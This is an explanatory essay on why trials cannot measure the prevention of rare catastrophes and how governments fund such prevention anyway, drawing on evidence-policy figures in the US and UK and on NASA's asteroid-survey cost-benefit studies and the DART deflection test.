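# How governments justify spending on catastrophe prevention without trial evidence, and what this implies for AI safety

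## Why trials cannot measure the prevention of rare disasters

Governments spend money to guard against disasters that are unlikely in any one year but would kill or harm very large numbers of people. They pay for telescopes that search for asteroids, stocks of drugs against biological attack, guards and locks on nuclear material, and safety rules that make catastrophic accidents less likely. When one of these measures works, nothing happens, but in most years nothing would have happened without it either. This makes it hard to say how much evidence should be enough to justify paying for it.

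Medicine's usual test of treatments for everyday problems is the randomized controlled trial, and some philanthropic funders apply the same standard to health and poverty programmes. No trial has shown that AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, prevents a catastrophe. Some of its supporters reply that it should not need trial evidence, because governments reasonably fund other catastrophe prevention without it. That argument depends on how well governments' substitutes for trials work, and they have failed as well as succeeded. It also depends on trials being impossible here, and some of the reasons people give for thinking so are much better than others.

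### What a trial measures

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who receives a measure. They might assign half of 3,000 patients to a new operation and half to the old one, then count the deaths in each group, or "arm". Because the assignment does not depend on age, wealth or health, any differences between the arms, apart from the operation, are due to luck. If the deaths differ by more than luck can plausibly explain, the operation is the likely cause.

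The comparison arm stands in for something nobody can see: the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set the problem out with two numbers for every "unit", which may be a patient, a household or a plot of land. Y(u, t) is the outcome if unit u gets the treatment, and Y(u, c) is the outcome if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

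Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

A unit either gets the treatment or does not, so no one can observe its outcome both with and without treatment. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trial uses many units to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. The estimate is the mean outcome among treated units minus the mean among untreated ones. Holland also described a "scientific solution", which is to assume that a unit behaves the same way each time. People make this assumption when they flick a switch on and off to see whether it controls a lamp. Laboratory science has made great progress using such assumptions, though no one can be completely certain of them.

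Comparing average outcomes between groups does not work for rare disasters, for three reasons. The disasters happen too rarely, there is often no second world to serve as a comparison group, and a proper experiment would require withholding protection or causing the harm.

### Too few events

Before a trial starts, its designers work out how many participants it needs. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, explain the two error rates that go into the sum. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding an effect when there is none. Power, usually 80% or 90%, is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the number needed in each arm is approximately

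n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the outcome without and with the measure, and p is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

In a trial of catastrophe prevention, the participants would be years. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a programme cuts that to 0.5%, the formula gives (0.239 + 0.103)² ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 years of observation in each arm. Over that time, around 47 catastrophes would occur in the arm without the programme and around 23 in the arm with it, so researchers would have to observe about 70 disasters to establish that the programme prevents them. If the starting risk is 0.1% a year and the programme again halves it, the trial would need about 47,000 years per arm. Even if a programme cut the risk tenfold, from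 1% to 0.1%, detecting the effect would take more than 1,000 years per arm.

Trials work in ordinary medicine because outcomes are common and patients are numerous. Hickey and colleagues give the example of a trial comparing two kinds of heart bypass, in which 25% of patients in one arm and 20% in the other were expected to die within ten years. The investigators needed 2,928 patients and enrolled 3,102. When the required sample is out of reach, Hickey and colleagues advise calculating the power of the available sample, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. For the catastrophe programme, 80 years per arm gives power of roughly 5%, so a positive result would be about as likely if the programme did nothing.

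Decades without a disaster are weak evidence that a prevention programme works, though people often cite them. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent tries, the highest rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who want to estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. The rule approximates the solution to (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, where r is the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. For a clean record of 80 years, about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, that rate is 3.7% a year, which implies a nearly one-in-three chance of disaster in any given decade.

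A long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a prevention programme works. If the programme had no effect and the risk were 1% a year, there would be about a 45% chance of 80 years without a disaster. If the programme had halved the risk to 0.5%, the chance would be about 67%. Someone who initially considered the two cases equally likely should therefore be only about 60% confident, after 80 years without a disaster, that the programme had worked.

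Very long records are more useful because they can put an upper bound on the probability of a rare disaster. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has existed to bound the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. But this bound covers only hazards that were present throughout the record, which leaves out the weapons and technologies of the past century. It also measures only the size of the danger, not the effect of prevention, because nobody was protecting early humans from hazards such as asteroids.

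### One world to treat

When a trial would see too few events, researchers usually add more units. Observing 94 countries for 50 years would supply the 4,700 years needed for one arm, and another 94 countries could form the other. A similar trial could work in principle for disasters that stay local, such as dam failures or explosions at chemical plants, because there are many dams and many plants.

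The largest catastrophes cross borders, so a trial cannot keep its treated and untreated countries separate. A pandemic that begins in an untreated country soon reaches the treated ones, and deflecting a large asteroid protects the control group too. A nuclear war that engulfs 188 countries should count as one observation rather than 188. The number of independent units therefore shrinks towards one, which is too few to estimate Holland's average.

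The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), noted that proving beyond doubt what causes climate change would take controlled experiments on the climate, which are impossible because there is "no spare Earth with which to experiment". Researchers use simulations instead. They average many runs of a climate model to separate its response to an outside influence, such as greenhouse gases, from the variation it produces by itself. They then look for the pattern of that response, called a "fingerprint", in real observations.

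This is a version of Holland's scientific solution, as are most of the methods governments use against catastrophe. An engineer who deflects a harmless asteroid runs a component test, an experiment on one part of a protective measure, and assumes that a dangerous asteroid would behave similarly. An official who counts dismantled warheads uses a proxy measure, a countable substitute for an outcome no one can observe. Hickey and colleagues similarly suggest that trials unable to recruit enough patients switch to a broader outcome that occurs more often. Each method relies on an assumption linking what is measured to what matters, and the quality of the evidence depends on how sound that assumption is.

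### What ethics rules out

Ethical objections alone rule out experiments that would cause the harm being studied. For example, no one may release smallpox in one of two cities to see whether a vaccine stockpile helps.

The objection that trials withhold protection is less clear-cut. A trial needs a group that goes without the measure, and if the measure works, people in that group may die for lack of it. But the trial is meant to find out whether the measure works, and when there is too little money or too few doses for everyone, a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing. The objection seldom matters much for rare catastrophes, because too few events occur for a trial to work anyway. It matters more in debates about measures that researchers could test, where it has a poor record, as medicine's long argument about parachutes shows.

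### Three questions inside one evidence bar

An evidence bar is the kind and strength of evidence a funder or regulator requires before it acts. A decision to pay for prevention involves evidence on at least three questions. Is the hazard real, and how likely and severe is it? Does the measure work? Is it worth its cost? A trial tests whether the measure works and helps show whether it is worth its cost, but usually reveals little about the hazard.

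A government deciding whether to store enough food to feed its country through the aftermath of a supervolcanic eruption has no direct evidence that the reserve would work, because no state has ever experienced an eruption on that scale. There is strong evidence that such eruptions happen, since Toba, in present-day Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago. Their frequency is much less certain; *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites an estimate of one Toba-sized eruption every 60,000 to 6 million years. Their severity is also disputed. Researchers once thought Toba had nearly wiped out humanity, but newer evidence makes that unlikely.

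The uncertainty about how often eruptions happen makes it uncertain whether the reserve is worth its cost. If the reserve would repay its cost ten times over at the high end of the frequency range, it would repay only a tenth of its cost at the low end. A finance minister who rejects the plan for "lack of evidence" could mean any of several gaps. Better geology would narrow the estimate of frequency, and tests of storage and rationing would help show how well the reserve would work. Demanding a randomized trial would not reduce the uncertainty about frequency.

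### The parachute argument

The best-known case against demanding trials is a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003). Smith and Pell searched medical databases for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that people have survived falls from more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and that parachutes themselves injure people. They argued that we must either accept that common sense may sometimes be enough or forbid parachutes outside a proper trial, and they invited the strictest advocates of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for one.

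In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) randomized 23 people to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The aircraft were parked, the average jump was 0.6 metres, and no one in either group died or suffered a major injury. The study is a joke, but it shows a real hazard of insisting on trial evidence, because the trial that is possible to run may leave out the danger that made the question worth asking.

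*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) is a more serious treatment of the question. In one example, a child has a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and a bead that has not moved for hours comes out within seconds. The technique worked for 15 of 19 children in one series, and Glasziou and colleagues saw no need for a trial before recommending it. Their rule of thumb for doing without a trial is that chance should be an unlikely explanation, with a probability below 1%, and the outcome should be more than ten times as frequent with the treatment as without it, or less than a tenth as frequent. Hidden differences between patients rarely produce a gap that wide.

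Biases in observational studies can produce modest apparent effects. Observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, but trials then showed that it raised the risk of heart disease. Smith and Pell used that episode in their satire, and Glasziou and colleagues note that the misleading effect was roughly twofold. A programme that halved the yearly risk of catastrophe would also have a twofold effect, which is small enough for bias to produce. Even a tenfold effect would not be convincing without a trial unless enough outcomes had been observed to rule out chance. Glasziou and colleagues also rank conditions by how predictable their course is without treatment, since a treatment effect is easiest to see against a steady background. A bead lodged in a child's nose is at the top of the ranking. Possible future events, such as a stroke, are at the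 bottom, and rare disasters belong there too.

Doctors have also applied the parachute comparison to treatments it doesn't fit. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* analysed papers published between 2016 and 2020 that cited either parachute study, and found 21 that likened a specific medical practice to a parachute. Trials had already tested 14 of those practices, and they refuted the claim in seven cases, supported it in five and gave mixed results in two. This count is slightly harsh, because two of the seven refuted papers, on hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and on stents for kidney arteries, made the different argument that existing trials were unreliable. Without those two, trials refuted five claims and supported five. Even the supported practices had modest effects compared with a parachute. They reduced the share of patients with a bad outcome, or raised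 the share with a good one, by between 7 and 44 percentage points.

That sample is small and covers only practices that someone managed to test, but it fits a wider pattern. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identified 396 medical reversals, cases in which a trial contradicted a practice that doctors had already adopted. Professionals' confidence that something obviously works is weak evidence that it does, even when they see the results of their work every week, and people who work on preventing catastrophes almost never see theirs.

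The parachute argument therefore supports catastrophe prevention less than it first appears to. It fairly answers anyone who treats the absence of a trial as proof that a measure is useless. But people trust parachutes because they know what happens to nearly everyone who falls from an aircraft without one, and have seen many people land safely with one. A government buying protection against an event that has never occurred has neither kind of knowledge, so it needs other reasons to think the measure works.

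## How much government spending rests on trial evidence

Governments require trial evidence for most new medicines and strongly favour it in a small group of social grants. For nearly everything else they accept weaker evidence or none, so funding catastrophe prevention without trials is not a special exemption. The amount of spending that has good evidence behind it is harder to establish, because the published estimates are rough and nearly all of them use a looser standard than trial evidence.

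### From drug licensing to evidence-based policy

The strictest requirement for evidence applies to drugs. In 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress made manufacturers prove that their drugs work. Since 1938 they had needed to show only that the drugs were safe. The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. It does not mention randomization, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, can accept a comparison with past patients when a disease runs a predictable course. For common conditions, though, manufacturers almost always run randomized trials. The FDA later added an exception, the Animal Rule, with biological, chemical and nuclear attacks in mind. It lets the agency approve a drug on animal evidence of efficacy when human efficacy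 trials would be unethical or infeasible.

Social policy took up trials later in the 1960s, without any such law. In 1968 federally funded researchers began randomly assigning about 1,300 low-income families, mostly in New Jersey, to receive a guaranteed income or not, to see whether the adults would work less. In the 1970s the RAND Health Insurance Experiment assigned families to insurance plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. Both experiments tested ideas that the government had not yet adopted. Trials of existing programmes became more common once officials could insist on them. From the late 1980s, states generally had to run a randomized evaluation in return for permission to depart from federal welfare rules.

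Tiered-evidence grants, which spread under President Obama, tie the size of an award to the strength of the evidence. In the first round of the Education Department's Investing in Innovation fund, in 2010, a project with a reasonable hypothesis could win up to $5 million, one with moderate evidence up to $30 million and one with strong evidence up to $50 million. Untested ideas start with small grants and can win larger ones if they produce good results. A programme to prevent a rare catastrophe could enter at the bottom tier, but it could move up only if the funder accepted results other than averted disasters.

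Other rules reserve a share of funding for approaches backed by evidence. A federal programme that sends nurses and other visitors to the homes of new parents must spend at least 75% of its grants on models that meet an evidence standard, which a trial or a strong non-randomized comparison can satisfy. Another grant helps unemployed people return to work, and states must spend at least 25% of it on approaches with strong causal evidence, according to the White House's *President Biden's Budget Invests in Evidence* (2022). In 2003, Oregon set a 75% funding threshold for evidence-based programmes at five state agencies, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Set Funding Thresholds That Promote Evidence-Based Programs* (2019).

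"Evidence-based" often means much less than "tested in a trial". The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on schools, recognises four levels of evidence. An approach can meet the lowest level with a rationale drawn from research and some effort to study its effects.

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) covers far more of government but requires less of each programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the Act's requirements in *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021). The 24 largest agencies must appoint evaluation officers, publish the policy questions they want to answer and the evidence they expect to gather, and assess their capacity to gather it. An agency can comply and still fund a programme that nobody has tested. It may also have little money for testing. *The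 Power of Evidence to Drive America's Progress* (Ciocca Eller, 2024) reports a survey in which more than half of the responding evaluation officers could direct less than $1 million a year to significant evaluations, and a third could direct nothing.

Britain relied mainly on advice. Its What Works network, launched in 2013, links centres that review research on subjects such as schooling and policing, then publish which approaches have good evidence. The health service in England must fund the drugs that NICE, the health centre, recommends, but the other centres can only try to persuade.

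### What the American figures count

A common claim is that less than 1% of US federal spending has rigorous evidence behind it. The usual source is *Can Government Play Moneyball?* (Orszag and Bridgeland, 2013), an article in *The Atlantic* by two former White House officials, one from each party. They wrote that less than $1 in every $100 of government spending had "even the most basic evidence" that it was money well spent. They called this the result of "rough calculations" and published neither the calculations nor a definition of basic evidence. The claim has since been credited to other people too. The Heritage Foundation's *How Many Social Programs Show Gold-Standard Evidence of Success?* attributes a version of it to the social policy scholar Ron Haskins.

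Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Orszag and Bridgeland put health care at roughly a quarter of federal spending and cited an estimate that more than half of treatments lack clear evidence of effectiveness. Many of the remaining treatments may have such evidence. If 4% of federal health spending went to those treatments, they alone would account for about 1% of all federal spending.

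The claim is more plausible if it covers only social programmes that rigorous studies have found to work. Ciocca Eller's count of grants gives a rough check. In 2013, three agencies put $660 million into six grant programmes that defined, prioritized or encouraged evidence of effectiveness. By 2023, 11 agencies put $30 billion into 254 such programmes, about 0.5% of the roughly $6.1 trillion that the federal government spent that year. The $30 billion overstates the money behind proven approaches, because it includes all the money in programmes that give applicants just a few extra points for citing a study.

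Results for America, the advocacy group that published Ciocca Eller's report, gives a more direct estimate on its *Federal Policymakers* page. It says less than a quarter of the more than $150 billion a year in grants meant to improve Americans' economic prospects goes to proven interventions, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. A quarter of $150 billion is about $37 billion, again around half of 1% of the federal budget.

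These percentages are small partly because they are shares of the whole federal budget, much of which goes on pensions, health insurance, defence and interest on the national debt. No trial is needed to find out whether pensions reach pensioners, and interest is not a programme that could work or fail. A fairer comparison is with the $1.1 trillion in grants and contracts that went to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in 2022. The $30 billion is a little under 3% of that, which is still low.

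Surveys of federal managers produce much higher numbers because they count weaker kinds of evidence. In GAO's 2020 survey, 95% of managers had at least one type of evidence about their programmes, but this could include customer satisfaction scores. Some 62% had programme evaluations or knew of them at their agency. GAO's *Program Evaluation* reports the results of a narrower question from a 2017 survey, in which 40% of managers said that someone had completed an evaluation in the past five years of any programme, operation or project they were involved in, while 39% did not know. GAO counts any systematic study of how well a programme is meeting its objectives as an evaluation, with or without a comparison group, so the share of managers with evidence from a trial must be smaller.

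A programme can also have been tested in a trial and failed. Orszag and Bridgeland reported that since 1990 the government had tested 11 large social programmes, costing more than $10 billion a year in total, in randomized trials. Ten showed weak or no positive effects. An evaluation had also found that parents and children in Even Start, a programme to improve literacy in poor families, gained no more than those in the control group, yet Congress gave it more than $1 billion over the Bush presidency before ending its funding around 2011.

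### What the British figures count

Britain's best-known figure has a clearer origin, a review that the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit completed in December 2019. Of the 108 projects that the government considered its most complex and strategically significant, only nine had robust evaluation plans, and those nine made up 8% of the projects' combined £432 billion in spending. Another 77 projects, with 64% of the spending, had no evaluation arrangements. The National Audit Office published these numbers two years later in *Evaluating government spending* (2021).

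The 8% covers only major projects, though it is often quoted as if it described government spending in general. The government held no data on how much of its routine activity was evaluated. The figure also counts evaluation plans, which may not lead to a useful study. The National Audit Office reviewed 34 finished evaluations for an earlier report, *Evaluation in government* (2013), and judged that 14 gave sufficient evidence of a policy's impact.

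The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and Cabinet Office, reported a much better result in its *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025). It found robust evaluation plans for 34% of 227 projects, accounting for 45% of the total cost of all 227. Some of the improvement comes from a broader definition of "robust". The 2019 review had not counted theory-based evaluations, which set out how a project is supposed to produce its effects and check whether each step happened, often without a comparison group. The 2025 review counted them if they were well designed. A plan could therefore count as robust without including a randomized trial, and the review gives no separate figure for trials.

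The results differed greatly by type of project:

| Type of project | Number of projects | Any evaluation plan | Robust plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infrastructure and construction | 68 | 84% | 68% |
| Government transformation and service delivery | 89 | 60% | 27% |
| Information and communications technology | 26 | 69% | 23% |
| Military capability | 44 | 36% | 2% |

For military projects, 2% is one project out of 44.

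### Law, feasibility or habit

Law explains much of where trials happen. Drug trials were feasible before 1962, but they became routine after Congress made proof of efficacy a condition of sale. Surgeons treat similar patients and can measure the same outcomes, but no US regulator has to approve a new operation before they adopt it, and trials of operations are much less common than trials of drugs. This is partly because surgeons cannot easily give patients a placebo operation, but the lack of a legal requirement surely contributes.

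Lawmakers chose to require trials for medicines because such trials are feasible. There are many patients, doctors can treat them separately, and outcomes usually appear within a few years. Tax collection has the same advantages, and Britain's tax authority has run randomized trials on debt management since 2012, according to PoliticsHome's *Governments must do better at learning lessons from past failures*. Warships and flood barriers have none of these advantages. Defence ministries and space agencies rely mostly on engineering tests, exercises and expert judgement, and disaster-protection agencies often add risk models and cost-benefit analysis. US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major safety rules, but they don't have to run a trial first.

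But feasibility cannot explain the whole pattern. Nobody can randomize a single railway either, and two thirds of British infrastructure projects still had robust evaluation plans. The Evaluation Task Force acknowledged that military outcomes are harder to define and measure. This may excuse many of the weak plans, but it does little to excuse the 64% of military projects that supplied no plan.

Much of the remaining gap is due to habit. Some project staff told reviewers that senior colleagues regarded evaluation as a "luxury". When the National Audit Office surveyed chief analysts at 16 departments, seven blamed a lack of demand from senior policy officials, and ten said departments did not build enough opportunity to learn into their policies. Pressure from senior officials helped. Between the two phases of the 2025 review, they wrote to project leaders asking for their evaluation plans,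 and the share of projects with robust plans rose from 22% to 34%. Some of those plans were probably under way already, but the projects had not become any easier to evaluate.

A government that funds asteroid surveys without a trial is treating them like most of its budget, so a critic who considers the missing trial disqualifying would have to reject much other spending too. But governments also funded Even Start without good evidence, and kept funding it after the evidence turned out to be unfavorable. The fact that a government funds something untested is therefore only weak evidence that the spending is reasonable. The precedents worth citing are those in which officials relied on some other good reason to believe a measure would work.

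### Cuts to American evaluation offices

The United States has recently weakened the offices that produce much of its evidence on social programmes. The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, had 192 staff in January 2025. A year later 170 of them had gone, mostly through layoffs, as GAO found in *Institute of Education Sciences*, published in December 2026. The institute's statistics centre shrank from 104 people to 12. The department also ended 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting its acting director. Some of those contracts were for studies that the law requires. The department said the layoffs reflected its commitment to efficiency and accountability.

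Some of this has since been reversed. From September 2025 the institute hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had laid off, and GAO concluded that the department had not understood the institute's staffing needs when it made the cuts. In February 2026 a report commissioned by the administration recommended ways to overhaul the institute, though Mahnken (2026), in *Can the Institute for Education Sciences Remake Itself?*, noted staffing and legal obstacles. Lieberman (2026) reported in *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* that the White House budget office withheld research funds for months, and that the institute finished spending more than $170 million only just before the money expired on 30 September 2026.

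Other departments made similar changes. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Irreparable Damage Being Done to Federal Policy Research and Evaluation* described cancelled contracts and office closures across federal research, and named the housing department's research office among those at risk. At the health department, a memo of 10 February 2026 gave officials 15 days to plan the transfer of research on family programmes from a central evaluation office to three programme offices, according to the Data Foundation's *Restructuring of ACF's Office of Planning, Research and Evaluation (OPRE)*. The move could bring research closer to the people who use it, but could also leave evaluators answering to the managers whose programmes they assess.

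These cuts left in place the Evidence Act and the rules that reserve grant money for tested approaches. But without new studies, agencies following those rules will increasingly have to choose among programmes that researchers tested years ago. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in January 2026, which has not become law, would have the White House budget office tell agencies how to define and apply "evidence-based" in their grants.

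Britain now requires every major government project to have an evaluation plan, published with its business case, according to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). The portfolio of major projects has shrunk from 227 to 213, but its total cost has risen from £834 billion to £996.3 billion. The government has promised that by March 2028 it will publish a new count of how many it evaluates well.

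## Asteroid surveys: estimating risk from impact records and models

The case for asteroid surveys is among the best documented for any spending against a low-probability catastrophe. NASA has twice asked a team of astronomers and engineers whether a bigger search for dangerous asteroids would be worth its cost. The first team published its answer in *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with newer data and models in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*.

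No asteroid impact in recorded history is known to have killed people on a large scale, so both teams had to calculate the risk rather than take it from death records. They counted the asteroids, estimated how often one hits Earth, modelled the damage and averaged it over time. Then they simulated how many asteroids each possible telescope would find, and compared the reduction in risk with the telescope's price.

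### Counting asteroids and impacts

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near Earth's orbit. Telescopes find the large, bright ones first, so the objects missing from a catalogue are mostly small. Astronomers can use the share of repeat sightings to estimate how many are missing. If a survey spots 100 asteroids of a certain size and 80 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80% complete for that size. Astronomers can check these estimates against craters on the Moon and the flashes of small asteroids burning up in the atmosphere, which are evidence of real impacts.

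From such data NASA's 2003 team fitted a simple formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometres:

N = 942 × D^(−2.354)

This gives 942 asteroids wider than 1 km and about 96,000 wider than 140 metres. From the known orbits, Stokes and colleagues put an average object's chance of hitting Earth at 1.66 in a billion per year. They estimated that there were 934 objects wider than 1 km, so one should hit about every 645,000 years, which they round to half a million in their summary.

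Small choices in estimating the number of asteroids can affect whether a survey goal counts as met. NASA's first target, the Spaceguard goal, was to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 1 km by the end of 2008. While preparing the 2017 report, the team noticed that the way it sorted rounded brightness values had inflated its estimate of how many such objects exist. The correction cut the estimate from 990 to 934. Astronomers had found 878 of them, so the correction alone raised the share found from 89% to 94%, above the 90% goal.

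### Averaging the damage

The expected annual loss is the yearly probability of each event multiplied by its harm, summed over all events. With only one kind of event, the sum is short. If an asteroid that would kill a billion people hits once every 500,000 years, the expected annual loss is

1/500,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

This average does not describe any real year, because such an asteroid would kill a billion people in about 0.02% of centuries and nobody in the rest. Stokes and colleagues cautioned that averages of this kind are meaningful only over very long periods. Governments can still use them to compare asteroids with hazards that kill some people every year.

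The teams did the same sum for many sizes of asteroid and added the results:

Expected annual loss = Σ fᵢ × Lᵢ

Here fᵢ is the chance that an asteroid in size group i hits in a given year, and Lᵢ is the average number of people it would harm. The 2003 team estimated Lᵢ for three kinds of damage. For blasts over land, it relied on nuclear tests, which show how far an explosion of a given energy destroys buildings. For impacts at sea, it modelled the waves and counted the people living in the areas they would reach. For the largest impacts, which could throw enough debris into the atmosphere to disrupt the climate, it assigned a share of humanity that would die, rising in steps from 10% for asteroids about 1.6 km wide to 90% for those about 10 km wide.

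The NASA report estimates yearly deaths for each size group of asteroids by dividing the deaths from one impact by the average number of years between impacts. An asteroid about 157 metres wide hits roughly every 14,000 years and destroys everything within 40 km. That circle covers about a hundred-thousandth of Earth's surface, so it would contain 58,000 people if a population of 6 billion were spread evenly. This gives about four deaths a year. An asteroid 2 km wide hits every 5.6 million years, but the report assumes it would kill 20% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, which gives about 210 deaths a year. The larger asteroid therefore adds about 50 times as much to the total, even though it hits about 400 times less often.

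A survey lowers the total by showing that particular asteroids will miss. If astronomers have found a fraction Cᵢ of a size group and none of those is on course for Earth, only the rest still count:

Remaining expected loss = Σ fᵢ × Lᵢ × (1 − Cᵢ)

The 2003 team expected existing surveys to find 84% of the 2 km asteroids by 2008, which would cut the estimated toll from asteroids of that size from about 210 deaths a year to 34.

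Across all asteroid sizes and all three kinds of damage, the team estimated the remaining loss in 2008 at about 300 casualties a year, with a range from 81 to 1,105. Stokes and colleagues estimated the loss remaining in 2023 at about 180 casualties a year. They valued those casualties and the property damage together at $757 million.

### Choosing a telescope

Both teams used simulations to test telescopes that did not yet exist. The software generated a population of asteroids and calculated which ones each telescope would see over the years, allowing for factors such as cloud, moonlight and the brightness of the night sky. The 2003 team compared 28 options, on the ground and in space. It deliberately assumed proven techniques and left out the more ambitious designs that other groups were planning. It found that a 1-metre telescope on Mauna Kea, in Hawaii, would outperform 2-metre and 4-metre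 telescopes in the south-western United States because Mauna Kea has clearer weather and steadier air.

The team recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects (those that can come within 7.5 million km of Earth's orbit) wider than 140 metres. This would remove 90% of the risk from asteroids under 1 km. Surveys that could do this within 20 years would cost $236 million to $397 million. In 2017 the estimate was $750 million to $2 billion for a search lasting 9 to 25 years, and Stokes and colleagues concluded that the search would need at least one telescope in space.

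The 2003 team expected its recommended survey to reduce the yearly loss from 300 casualties to fewer than 30. It valued each casualty at $1.6 million, a world average scaled down from American figures, so preventing 270 casualties would be worth about $430 million a year. By this rough calculation, the survey would pay for itself in less than a year of full benefits. In 2017, the expected reduction was from 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80. If the dollar loss falls in proportion, the benefit would be about $420 million a year, and the survey would pay for itself in roughly two to five years.

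This payback time starts when the survey reaches its goal, which could take decades, although some of the benefit comes earlier. The calculation values a dollar of benefit next century the same as a dollar now. It also assumes that somebody will stop any asteroid found on course for Earth, at no further cost. And it treats the estimated average loss as certain, although parts of that estimate changed enormously between the two reports.

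### How far the models moved

| | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near-Earth objects wider than 140 m | about 96,000 | about 25,000 |
| Yearly loss from land impacts, all asteroids | 61 | 47 |
| Yearly loss from tsunamis, all asteroids | 182 | 3 |
| Yearly loss from global effects, all asteroids | 1,011 | 2,435 |
| Yearly loss from undiscovered asteroids only | 293 | 180 |
| Tsunamis' share of the loss from undiscovered asteroids | 53% | under 1% |

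The 2017 summary gives the tsunami share of the risk as ">1%", but this looks like a misprint for "<1%", because the same sentence assigns 5% to land impacts and 95% to global effects, which already add up to 100%. The report's detailed figures also imply that tsunamis account for only about one of the 180 casualties expected each year from undiscovered asteroids.

Some of the fall in tsunami risk comes from a change in what the teams counted. The 182 "casualties" in the 2003 estimate were people living where the water would reach. The team expected most of them, perhaps 90%, to escape, and used the number as a proxy for property damage. The three casualties in the 2017 estimate are people the waves would kill or injure. Stokes and colleagues also estimated that about 40 people a year would be living in the flooded areas. Measured by the number of people living in flooded areas, the risk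 fell by a factor of four or five rather than sixty.

That is still a large revision, and 40 is below the 2003 team's minimum of 59. Much of the fall is probably because there turned out to be far fewer asteroids a few hundred metres wide than the simple formula predicted. Later research also indicated that asteroids exploding in the air barely disturb the sea, and that only about 1% of the energy striking the surface goes into waves. The 2003 team knew of an argument that such waves would break on the continental shelf before reaching the coast, and tried to allow for it in its range, but the range was still too narrow.

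In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly through broken glass. The event revealed another gap in the 2003 model, which had counted no harm from objects of 30 metres, even in its worst case, because it covered only blasts strong enough to kill. The 2017 model included injuries.

Despite all these changes, the teams favoured a 140-metre target in both years, and the benefits comfortably exceeded the costs each time. This is some evidence that the decision was sound, because an error in one part of the model did not overturn it. But the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Several people worked on both, and the better data on asteroid numbers, blasts and waves had improved the parts of the model that mattered least by 2017. The most important numbers in the 2017 model were also the least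 tested. About 95% of the remaining risk came from global effects, and for these the team reused the 2003 estimates of what share of humanity would die.

If the 2017 team overstated the benefit tenfold, the surveys would take 18 to 48 years to pay for themselves. A cheap survey might still be worth funding, but the case for the most expensive ones would be weak. An error of that size is possible, since in 2003 the team's low estimate of the remaining global risk was three deaths a year, against a central estimate of 88.

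### Finding an asteroid is not stopping it

Detecting an asteroid does not by itself change whether it will hit Earth. The 2003 report by Stokes and colleagues nevertheless described surveys as eliminating risk, though it more often referred to "characterizing" risk, which is more accurate.

The expected loss still falls because a survey shows which asteroids are dangerous. In the unlikely event that one is on course for Earth, people may have decades to deflect it. The calculation therefore counts lives that only a deflection would save as a benefit of the survey. If deflection would work half the time, the benefit is half as large as if it always worked. In 2003 NASA's team wrote that a deflection campaign "could presumably prevent the impact", but no one had ever tried to deflect an asteroid.

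NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to Earth. The collision shortened its orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The change was so large because rock flying off the surface pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, making the total push roughly 3.6 times what the spacecraft's momentum alone would have supplied. Model estimates of this effect had varied, and measuring it on a real asteroid required a collision.

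DART showed that a spacecraft can steer itself into a small asteroid never before seen up close and measurably change the asteroid's motion. It did not test other parts of asteroid defence, since the target was known years in advance and no government had to decide under time pressure whether to launch. Other asteroids may be more solid or more fragile than Dimorphos, and so respond differently.

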